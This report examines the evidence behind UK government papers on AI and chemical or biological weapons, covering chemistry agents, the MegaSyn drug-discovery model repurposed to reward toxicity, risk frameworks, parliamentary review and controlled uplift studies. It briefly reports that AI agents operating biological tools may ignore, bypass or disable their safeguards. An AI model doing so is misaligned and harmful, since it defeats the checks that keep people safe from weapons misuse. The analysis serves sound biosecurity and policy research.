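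ChemCrow had a separate safeguard that checked a compound against international lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients before planning a synthesis. It stopped if it found a match and gave a warning if the compound only resembled something on the lists. This check doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, but it works best for chemicals that governments already know about. ChemCrow also asked the user's permission before starting a synthesis, which guards against accidents but not against a malicious user.

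The two teams drew different conclusions about the danger. Boiko and colleagues called for guardrails and withheld their full code and prompts until the United States had regulations on AI in science, although they acknowledged that others could reproduce the results with existing software. Bran and colleagues released a public version of their code. In 2024 they wrote that extensive safeguards were "not currently essential", because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of its individual tools. The department cited both preprints in the discussion paper for what the agents could do, but did not mention either team's findings or conclusions about misuse.

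### From a working agent to a chemical weapon

The preprints support the discussion paper's claim that a language model can directly instruct laboratory robots, at least for small, standard reactions. They are much weaker evidence about chemical weapons. Boiko and colleagues had already put the ingredients on the robot, so the agent only had to choose among them. ChemCrow could look up whether a compound was for sale and at what price, but this does not show that it could persuade a supplier to sell a regulated chemical.

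Production and delivery are further problems. Making a small amount of a harmless product in a well plate does not show that the same system could make a useful quantity of a substance that is dangerous to handle. Neither team studied storage or delivery. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, lists specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and tacit expertise as the current limits on the risk, but it also describes AI models as progressively overcoming them.

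Robots might remove part of the need for tacit knowledge, since they can measure and mix reliably without a skilled operator. A cloud lab could also supply the equipment, but its staff can screen customers' requests. For this reason, Boiko and colleagues considered fully monitored cloud labs safer than privately connected machines. An attacker using a cloud lab would need less laboratory skill but would have to get past the company's checks, so how much automation helps attackers depends a good deal on how careful the companies are.

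### The drug-discovery experiment

The discussion paper's passage on weapons does not mention the best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons, which Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Sean Ekins and another colleague published in 2022. Ekins was the head of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the company behind the MegaSyn software that GO-Science later used as an example. His later presentation in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* includes the article's opening pages. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about how others might misuse its technology. Urbina and Ekins had not thought about the question before.

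MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally it rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers had it reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers left details of the method out of the article, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the program had run on a 2015 Mac, and that the researchers decided not to narrow the list or test any of the substances.

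The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a medical tool. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, points out that the experiment did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Many molecules that such a program flags may not be. In a made-up example, a program considers a million molecules, of which 1,000 are extremely toxic. If it correctly flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, its list will contain 900 correct entries and 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of the molecules on it will be as toxic as predicted. Eight percent of 40,000 would still be more than 3,000 molecules, but nobody could tell which ones they were without making and testing them.

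A new molecule may not be much use to an attacker. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), some of whom were members of the laboratory that had organised the conference, called the experiment a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. But they pointed out that chemists already know how to make traditional chemical weapons, so these would be easier to pursue than new ones. Margaret Kosal, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, told Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, that making a toxic compound and handling it safely is difficult even when its properties are known, and harder when they are not.

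Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it could readily lead to weapons. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, replied in effect that a tool could shorten the work by quickly producing many candidates. Both could be right, since a well-funded programme with its own chemists might benefit from a list of candidates that would be useless to an amateur.

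It is odd that the department left the experiment out. The discussion paper's introduction to misuse warns that frontier AI may help people "design biological or chemical weapons", and this was the obvious study to cite on chemical weapons. MegaSyn is a specialised tool, but so are AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion, which the passage mentions, so it covers tools for designing proteins but none for designing toxic chemicals. The imbalance is common. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper from July 2026, notes that most of the attention to dual-use risks over two decades has gone to biology and advanced AI. However, MegaSyn is not a language model, so citing it would not have supported the department's claims about frontier AI.

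### Wider access and greater harm

For biology, the most useful idea in the discussion paper's sources is a distinction that the department did not pass on. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink argued that language models and biological design tools create different risks. Language models make existing knowledge available to more people. Design tools extend what skilled people can do, and so increase the worst harm that a biological weapon could cause. Sandbrink illustrated this with a diagram of four cases:

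| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | Skilled groups could cause greater harm | More people could cause that greater harm |

A simple formula shows why the combination matters most:

Expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

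Language models would mainly affect the first two terms, and design tools the third. If language models doubled the number of successful attacks and design tools tripled the harm from each, the expected harm would be six times as high. This holds only if the additional attackers can use the design tools. If only experts can, each additional attack would cause no more harm than one carried out without the tools.

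The distinction isn't absolute. Sandbrink noted that design tools could also widen access if their designs worked first time, without laboratory testing, and that general language models might eventually design better than the specialised tools. Sandbrink described most of these risks as "still largely speculative".

Sandbrink also divided tacit knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. A chatbot probably could not provide physical skill, such as handling a pipette, though robots might replace it. An AI assistant could more plausibly supply the small adjustments to a procedure that people can put into words but rarely write down, or combine knowledge from several fields. The UK papers treated tacit knowledge as a single obstacle, so readers could not tell which parts of that obstacle AI was likely to weaken.

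All three UK papers left out the question of whether design tools could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. According to Sandbrink, the United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops. Weapons with more predictable effects might be more attractive to states. Kosal thought that discussions of AI paid too little attention to states' motives, and asked why a state would want a biological weapon instead of a nuclear or conventional one.

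Specialists still use Sandbrink's distinction. At a January 2026 meeting of experts, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that some participants emphasised the spread of knowledge through language models, while others worried more about what design tools could do for sophisticated groups. The federation concluded that the two problems together were harder to govern with a single set of rules.

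### From a designed protein to a pathogen

The protein studies in the discussion paper's footnotes cover very different work. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have released AlphaFold's predicted structures for most catalogued proteins. RFdiffusion instead designs new proteins to have a chosen structure or function. Ogden and colleagues studied adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes in gene therapy. They mapped how changes to the virus's shell affected its fitness, and used the map to guide the design of new shells.

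The other two studies are about protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Madani and colleagues used one to generate working proteins from several families. Ahmed Elnaggar and colleagues (listed under "Ahmed" in the discussion paper's footnote) built another, Ankh, for general-purpose protein modelling.

These were important advances, and computational protein design has already produced an approved COVID-19 vaccine, Hunter reported. But none of the five studies was about making a pathogen. Ogden and colleagues came closest, because they worked on part of a virus. A pathogen has to enter a host, reproduce, evade the immune system and, to cause an epidemic, spread to other people. A protein that does one of these jobs well may not help with the others, and a change that improves one property may damage another. In December 2023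 Sandbrink still described design tools as limited to proteins with relatively simple, single functions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts gave success rates of 20 to 50 percent for single proteins. If a design had to meet four independent requirements, each with odds like these, the chance of meeting all four would be between 1 in 625 (0.2⁴) and 1 in 16 (0.5⁴). A well-equipped laboratory could make and test several hundred designs, but a beginner might struggle to make one, which is a good reason to expect design tools to help skilled groups first. The odds of designing a whole pathogen would be lower still, because that is much harder than meeting four requirements for a protein.

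David Baker, one of the scientists behind RFdiffusion, and the geneticist George Church thought it highly unlikely that anyone could create a dangerous agent in a single attempt, even with AI. They proposed keeping a record of all the DNA that companies and laboratory machines make, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. A computer design is harmless until someone produces it, which usually starts with synthetic DNA. Sandbrink also wanted governments to make DNA companies screen their orders. But design tools may make screening less reliable, because existing systems look for sequences that resemble known dangers, and a new protein might not resemble any.

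The discussion paper's phrase "single simple functions" is out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an association of AI companies, describes Evo 2, which is trained on genetic data and can predict the effects of genetic changes and support genome-scale design. This is much more ambitious than designing a single protein, but it doesn't mean that a designed genome will work as intended in a living organism, or that an amateur could build one.

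### Whether general models make design tools easier to use

The discussion paper says that frontier AI can instruct specialised AI systems and make them more accessible. ChemCrow supports the claim about instruction, because some of the tools that GPT-4 operated were themselves AI models. The claim about access is plausible, since Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow partly because many chemists lacked the computing skills to use such tools. But they did not test whether ChemCrow solved that problem.

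The difficulty is similar in biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a user often has to choose the right tool, use a command line, prepare the input in the correct format, write short programs, interpret technical results and pass them to the next tool. These are mostly computer tasks, at which AI agents have improved a great deal since 2023, so AI is likely to remove these obstacles sooner than the ones in the laboratory.

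Evidence from biology came in June 2026, when Lee and colleagues at the research institute RAND published an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum cites it as evidence that agents can already carry out initial steps in choosing and operating several biological tools. The assessment supports the department's claim much better than ChemCrow did, but it does not show whether people do better with an agent than with the tool alone. Operating a tool correctly also doesn't guarantee a good design. The forum expected agents to coordinate several advanced tools through a longer project "in the near future", which implies that they could not yet do so reliably.

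General models are also starting to do the work of specialised tools, as both Sandbrink and the department had predicted. In 2025 a model based on Google's Gemma language models generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. The forum also warned that agents might help people without expertise to adapt biological tools or build new ones. If that happened, restricting access to the most dangerous tools would be less effective, because an agent might be able to reconstruct some of their functions from published research.

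The forum concluded from recent experimental work that safeguards inside individual biological tools may not be enough either, because AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It cited a July 2026 RAND study of software barriers by Barkan and colleagues. In 2023 the department had blamed the difficulty of safeguarding design tools on their open release. By 2026 the agents operating the tools had added to that difficulty, and the forum recommended additional controls on the agents, along with screening by the companies that make DNA.

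## How outside experts judged the evidence

Outside experts have written much more about the studies behind the UK papers than about the papers themselves. Two members of the discussion paper's review panel later helped to write sceptical reviews of this research, which is one reason criticism of the studies is easily confused with criticism of the papers. A critic of the MIT exercise can still agree with the discussion paper, in which the department called the effect of current systems "still limited".

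### Judgements of the UK papers: first reactions

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* is a collection of statements that the centre, which supplies British journalists with comments from scientists, gathered on the day Sunak spoke. More than 20 people contributed. Most wrote about regulation, jobs, education or disinformation, and direct comment on the passages about weapons is scarce. Three contributors mentioned weapons, and only one of the three discussed how the government had treated the subject. (The centre's headline also credits the discussion paper to GO-Science, so journalists were not alone in confusing the papers.)

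That contributor was Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham's Institute of Microbiology and Infection. She was "pleased by the UK Government's framing of the issues" and thought the risks were "not over-hyped". She had co-written the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, which the department cited more than any other work on weapons. Her approval is good evidence that the department had not distorted her report, but it isn't an independent check of the report's accuracy.

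Wheeler added that frontier models posed less risk at the time than models built for specific tasks in biology. She expected this to change as models began to combine scientific literature, images and biological data. Because the discussion paper had set narrow systems aside, it gave only one paragraph to the kind of model she considered riskier.

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called it "a legitimate concern" that AI might help terrorists create new weapons. But he warned that it would be technically hard to make models filter out sensitive information, and that somebody would have to decide what to filter. Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, was criticising Sunak's speech, not the discussion paper, when he dismissed talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction as "emotive claims" that distract from present harms. His objection is about priorities,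 so it could be right even if everything Sunak said about weapons was true.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued that language models had not developed an ability to reason, and doubted that making them larger would stop them from inventing facts. He did not mention weapons, but if he was right, larger models would still have given novices unreliable advice, and the department's reassurance would have held for longer. His argument is now a weak reason for calm, because the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has since grown from minutes to hours, according to METR figures that GO-Science cited in 2026. This does not necessarily refute his prediction, which was only about size, since developers have also improved models in other ways.

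None of the panel's eight members contributed to the collection, but their silence there is no sign of agreement or disagreement.

### Judgements of the UK papers: the House of Lords inquiry

The most thorough official review was the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence. It reviewed the technology and the government's whole approach to it, and used the UK papers as sources without assessing their passages on weapons.

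The committee listed "biological or chemical release" first among three plausible routes to a catastrophe, followed by destructive cyber tools and critical infrastructure failure. As a guide, it described a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion of damage. It concluded that such catastrophes were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out, especially as more capable models became openly available.

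The committee's "unlikely" is hard to turn into a number. On the yardstick that intelligence analysts use, the word means a 25 to 35 percent chance, which would be alarmingly high for a disaster with thousands of deaths. The committee presumably meant something much lower, though it did use the yardstick's language when it called existential risk a "remote chance".

In its paragraph on weapons, the committee wrote that there was already evidence that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and explain how to engineer them. This is a stronger claim than the department's statement that systems "may provide instruction", and the committee's only source for it was the MIT exercise. The committee did not mention that there was no comparison with web search, although the department had acknowledged this three months earlier in a paper that the committee cited several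 times.

The committee ended the paragraph more cautiously, writing that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. It cited the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, which supports this claim well, and the ChemCrow preprint, which is an odd choice because ChemCrow's developers had presented their system as a way to lower barriers.

All three sources were already in the discussion paper's footnotes, so the committee's agreement with the department on what models can do is not independent. The committee used a broader range of sources for its judgement about the next three years, citing oral evidence and written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the department. Three of those organisations sell language models, and the department had published the discussion paper.

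The committee also mentioned weapons in its section on near-term risks, where it expected harm to range from minor to moderate. Its "reasonable worst case" for terrorism included a rise in attacks made possible by a language model's instructions for building weapons. It did not specify the kind of weapon. For scale, it noted that terrorism had killed 93 people in England and Wales between 2003 and 2021.

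The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". But it also asked the new AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that there were no agreed warning indicators, whereas those for pandemics were well understood. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". The UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, a summary for the public, repeats the point and gives biological attacks, but not chemical ones, as an example of a catastrophic risk.

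Two members of the discussion paper's panel gave evidence to the committee, which did not quote either of them on weapons. John McDermid said engineers could not yet analyse language models for sudden failures as they do aircraft software, and Irene Solaiman said social harms were difficult to measure.

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, sent the reply in April, and it appeared on 2 May as *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024). In the section on risk, Donelan (2024) did not discuss the paragraph on weapons or promise the assessment the committee had asked for. But she confirmed that biological and chemical misuse would be among the first things the AI Safety Institute tested, and cited the discussion paper as the basis for that choice. She also pointed to an internal register of AI risks and to an international scientific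 report led by Yoshua Bengio, another member of the panel.

The government treated the same uncertainty as a reason both to start testing immediately and to delay legislation. Donelan wrote that ministers would not rush to legislate before they fully understood the risks, but that some binding requirements on developers would eventually be necessary.

### Judgements of the studies: the sceptical case

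Panel members helped to write two academic works that set out the sceptical case in detail. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), and Sara Hooker co-wrote a review by Peppin and colleagues, published in December 2024. Solaiman commented on a draft of the review. Neither work assesses the UK papers. The two works are not fully independent, since Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani helped to write both. Several of the other authors worked for companies that release open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face, Cohere and Mistral, and would have something to lose from strict rules, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

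Kapoor and colleagues built their analysis around a simple idea:

Marginal risk = risk to society with the model − risk to society without it

Marginal risk is broader than uplift, which concerns how well people perform a task. If a chatbot helps beginners design an experiment but every supplier refuses to sell them the materials, the uplift is real but the marginal risk may be close to zero. A model can also increase the marginal risk without making anyone more competent, if it persuades more people to try.

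Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis of marginal risk into six steps. They designed the steps for open models, whose inner workings anyone can download, but the steps make sense for any model. The last column below is this report's own application of the steps to the discussion paper's treatment of weapons.

| Step | What an analyst should explain | What the discussion paper offered |
|---|---|---|
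| Threat | Who would attack, how and with what resources | A general reference to "less sophisticated threat actors" |
| Existing risk | How great the danger is without the model | Nothing |
| Existing defences | What already stops attackers | Brief remarks on supply chains and laboratory barriers |
| Marginal risk | What the model adds | An admission that studies had not controlled for web search |
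| Ease of defence | How society could respond to any new danger | A remark that open-source design tools are hard to safeguard |
| Uncertainty | What the judgement assumes and how sure it is | An acknowledgement that experts disagree |

The department did better on the last step than on most of the others. Its largest omission was the second step, establishing how likely a biological or chemical attack was before chatbots. Without some idea of that likelihood, a reader can't tell whether "lower barriers" means a large change or a trivial one.

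Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. Their example for biology was the follow-up to the MIT exercise, in which participants used an open model from Meta. They judged that it left out four of the six steps, including any evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete assessment is insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but is not necessarily flawed.

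They did not design the framework to make every risk look small. They found that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk when used to make fake sexual images of real people, because the models let people without special skills make images that had previously taken some expertise. Evidence of this risk was available because there had already been victims and incidents.

The sceptical argument about weapons starts with the claim that the information is already available. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of a model repeating biological facts from Wikipedia. In January 2024 an American government commission on biotechnology, which Peppin and colleagues quoted, said that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing new "beyond what is already available on the internet".

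In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn examined a citation in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper cited OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation as evidence that the model could rework harmful compounds. In the only relevant passage 1a3orn could find, OpenAI described the compounds as publicly available online.

The sceptics also argued that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle. 1a3orn compared the problem with nuclear weapons, where governments control refined uranium instead of censoring physics textbooks, and cited a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had argued that developing a working weapon is far harder than learning the basic science.

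Peppin and colleagues made this point about the whole chain of steps from malicious intent to the release of an agent. Information helps mostly near the beginning, and they knew of no experiment linking better information to success at the later stages. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

That figure can support either side. A sceptic can say that 30,000 people are a tiny fraction of humanity, while someone worried about a single catastrophic act can say that they are already a lot of people and that anything that enlarged the group would be alarming. One of the figure's two sources is testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise, in which he warned of agents "as lethal as nuclear devices".

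The review also calls the practical barriers "formidable", which is stronger than its own table suggests. The table, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, rates the barrier as high for two of five kinds of pathogen, including entirely new ones, and medium for the other three.

1a3orn made a similar argument about the chemistry agents. ChemCrow's tools relied on a great deal of human expertise, so anyone able to build such a system probably would not need a language model's help with the chemistry. This was a reasonable objection to treating the preprint as evidence about amateurs, but it is weaker if someone else has already built and released the system, because the user then benefits from the experts' work without having their skills.

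The third part of the case is that the early studies did not compare the models with web search, so they could not show what the models had added. 1a3orn went further and argued that nothing in this research could have led to the conclusion that open models were safe. This is slightly unfair to the MIT exercise, because it would have been reassuring if the chatbots had produced nonsense for an hour.

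1a3orn also suspected that funding had biased the evidence. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, had supported many of the organisations involved, and 1a3orn thought it might have got the alarming footnotes it wanted. Several readers of *Propaganda or Science* replied to this point. One, who worked for a research group the foundation funded, said they had almost never known it to ask for work on a particular subject. Another pointed out that the foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, the source of 1a3orn's evidence that knowledge was not the main barrier.

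For biological design tools, Peppin and colleagues relied more on the tools' weaknesses than on missing comparisons. Even AlphaFold's predicted structures had worked less well than experimental ones in some methods of drug discovery. Biological data are expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expected these tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI. That unpredictability is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts, but it also means the tools could improve faster than expected.

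By the time Peppin and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had run the first comparisons of AI with web search and found no statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing the possibility altogether "would be irresponsible".

### Judgements of the studies: the case for acting before there is proof

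Wheeler took the opposing view in October 2023, saying "we can't afford to wait until we've seen evidence of harm." The department took a similar position at the end of the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, where it described itself as proactive "rather than waiting".

The first reason is the size of the possible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic would kill ten million people and that AI adds one chance in 10,000 each year that someone starts one:

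10,000,000 deaths × 1/10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

A danger of that size would justify expensive precautions, even though an AI-assisted pandemic would occur in only one year in 10,000. Waiting for an attack before acting would be a terrible policy. But if the added chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is one death a year, and the precautions might do more harm than good by slowing medical research. The argument shows why a small probability can matter, but it doesn't establish that the probability is one in 10,000, and none of the studies cited in the UK papers measured that probability or anything similar.

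The two sides also had different disasters in mind. 1a3orn took the 2001 US anthrax attacks, which killed five people, as an example and argued that society could accept a hundred such attacks if open models helped cure several cancers. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one reader objected that the right comparison was a pandemic, and that people in biosecurity thought the worst cases might involve billions of deaths. A biologist who had been in a forecasting group on the subject agreed, and added that there were very good reasons not to publish the details.

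In 2023 Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing its models. The company judged that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone could. It described the effect as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and said serious risks might arrive in two to three years. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Congress much the same. 1a3orn quoted both statements and called them the best evidence in the set, but complained that nobody outside the company could see the data. It was also unclear whether the experts had spent as much time using a search engine.

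The complaint was fair, but Anthropic had at least given a forecast with a date. In May 2025 it announced new safeguards, which GO-Science later cited, at about the time it had said they might be needed. Anthropic therefore acted consistently with its forecast, but this was not an independent test, because the company both made the prediction and judged the danger.

Some of the better arguments that the risk will grow don't depend on any particular study. If a model can speed up the search for cancer treatments, much of that ability should also help someone who wants to do harm, because the underlying biology overlaps. For that reason, one reader of *Propaganda or Science* who favoured open models thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument". The reader wanted evidence that AI was more useful for weapons than for other things, since people would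 not ban paper or electric light for helping a weapons laboratory. Another reader replied that the comparison should be between attack and defence. A tool that helps everyone equally might still make the world more dangerous if attackers can use it immediately but vaccines take months.

Some historical evidence also suggests that a lack of knowledge can be an obstacle. In the preprint that the department cited, Sandbrink suggested that a chatbot might have corrected a basic scientific misunderstanding that is thought to have hindered the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, so the example suggests that even trained people have gaps a tutor could fill, and that a good education doesn't guarantee success.

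The third reason is that some decisions can't be undone. Kapoor and colleagues had doubts about the evidence but agreed that once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall the copies. Wheeler was especially worried about open release because nobody can place safeguards on such systems or track how people use them.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* therefore recommended that developers not openly release a model if they find that it poses significant threats and that these outweigh the benefits. 1a3orn had described the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, and several readers objected that it did not claim existing models were too dangerous. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but replied that the policies were meant to start soon, regardless of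 when models would become dangerous.

1a3orn's deeper worry was that laws are also hard to reverse. When a reader suggested temporary regulation while researchers did better studies, 1a3orn answered that regulators are cautious, that rules tend to tighten, and that a "temporary" limit on open models would probably last. Each side feared a different irreversible mistake, so someone's position on regulation may depend less on their view of the evidence than on whether they think it is easier to repeal a law or to live with a dangerous model that anyone can download.

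Finally, a lack of controlled evidence is not evidence of safety. Before anyone had run a trial, nobody knew whether chatbots helped, and that ignorance was no more comforting than it was alarming. Even a trial that finds nothing may settle less than it seems to. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives real uplift. A small trial would detect the uplift half the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if it didn't. After a trial that finds nothing, the chance of real uplift is:

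(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 12 percent

The result should make that person slightly less worried, but it applies only to the model in the trial, so a newer model would need its own trial.

Peppin and colleagues, who were sceptical of the evidence, headed their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who warn of danger. Wheeler, a biosecurity researcher who praised the discussion paper, put the burden on those who would wait. But both implied that the paper had focused on the wrong models. Wheeler thought specialised biological models were the greater risk in 2023, and Peppin and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers and governments direct their attention to models developed for biology. The discussion paper had largely left those models out.

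### How opinion moved in 2025 and 2026

The first sign of change appeared in the sceptics' own review, where Peppin and colleagues reported OpenAI's finding that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still considered the risk limited, because the model gave experts no new knowledge and could not replace the hands-on skill that other people lacked. A year earlier, the debate had been mostly about complete beginners. Now OpenAI acknowledged that its model gave some help to trained people, who are the ones with a realistic chance of completing the laboratory work.

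By 2026 attention had shifted again, to AI agents that operate biological software. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expected people would soon send their biological questions to an agent, which would run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Moulange had commented on the draft of the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. The article adds that most design tools are open source and lack safeguards, and that agents are difficult to control.

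This is close to what Wheeler predicted in 2023. It also weakens the sceptics' first argument, because a search engine can't run a design tool.

The second part of the case has lasted longer. Materials and hands-on skill were still obstacles, though weakening ones, according to the 2026 review of general-purpose models in chemistry. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that January were also still divided over whether to worry more about chatbots or design tools.

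Transformer frames the remaining disagreement as a question of whom AI would help most. It describes the typical American mass shooter as a man in his thirties who acts alone and has no particular expertise or resources. The number of potential attackers could grow enormously if AI mainly helps people like him. It would grow much less if AI mainly helps trained biologists, but each of them would be far more likely to succeed.

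## What controlled tests found afterwards

RAND was already making the comparison with web search that the discussion paper found missing when the department published the paper. Earlier in October 2023, RAND had released an interim report on an exercise in which some teams planned a fictional biological attack with a chatbot and others used only the internet. RAND published the results in January 2024. Researchers have since made the same comparison with other written tasks, newer models and, from 2025, real laboratory work.

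### Planning exercises

RAND's participants were experts playing malicious non-state actors, according to its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Fifteen teams of three each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one team in each scenario had one chatbot and another team had a different one. All the teams could use the internet.

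*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a chatbot and those made without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. Only eight teams used a chatbot in the main comparison, so one unusually able team could have changed the average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each team.

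RAND concluded in its announcement that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the exercise had tested only planning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed a week later. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Experts from Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

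GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save its users any time. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". It also found from the search histories that some dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, which helps explain why the model added so little.

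With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the study could only have detected a very large effect. The smallest difference that such a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

(The standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) OpenAI had given the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. This might explain their larger gain, so the result doesn't show that experts benefit more, either.

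Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, later ran a much bigger planning exercise. It is the only one of these studies with a controlled comparison for chemical weapons. Its 527 participants had some relevant education but no degree in the subject, except in the nuclear part, which required no background. For each kind of weapon, about 45 people planned a fictional attack with an unreleased AI model, and about 90 did so with a search engine. Half of the search-engine group then revised their plans using the model. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

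The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared in both the new plans and the revised ones. By that rule, they found no material uplift for chemical or biological weapons. They did find it for radiological weapons, and added safeguards before wider release. The rule is demanding, since a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet it. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of the revised plans, but not the science.

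The same study shows that good instruction from a model does not always produce uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical cases they rated and 19 percent of the biological ones. Yet the science in the chemical plans made with the model was no better than in those made with a search engine.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

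The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It published its first overall account of this testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

The institute wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, and gave them to people with doctorates or similar professional experience. These experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. In early 2024 a model beat the experts' biology score for the first time. By 2025 the best models exceeded it by about 60 percent, which means a score of about 61 percent (0.38 × 1.6). Models were catching up quickly in chemistry.

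Models did better still at working out why an experiment had failed. In biology, the best scored about 83 percent, compared with 44 percent for experts. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs of laboratory work.

The exact margins may be unreliable. Other language models marked many of the answers, and the ChemCrow study had found that GPT-4 gave higher marks to fluent answers than chemists did. The institute described checking its automatic markers as a significant part of its work. The experts' low scores also reflect the breadth of the questions, and a specialist would presumably do better on questions within a narrow field.

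These scores compare models with experts, so they don't measure uplift. The institute measured uplift separately by asking non-experts to write a laboratory procedure in virology, some with AI and some with the internet alone. It found that AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible procedure by 4.7 (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

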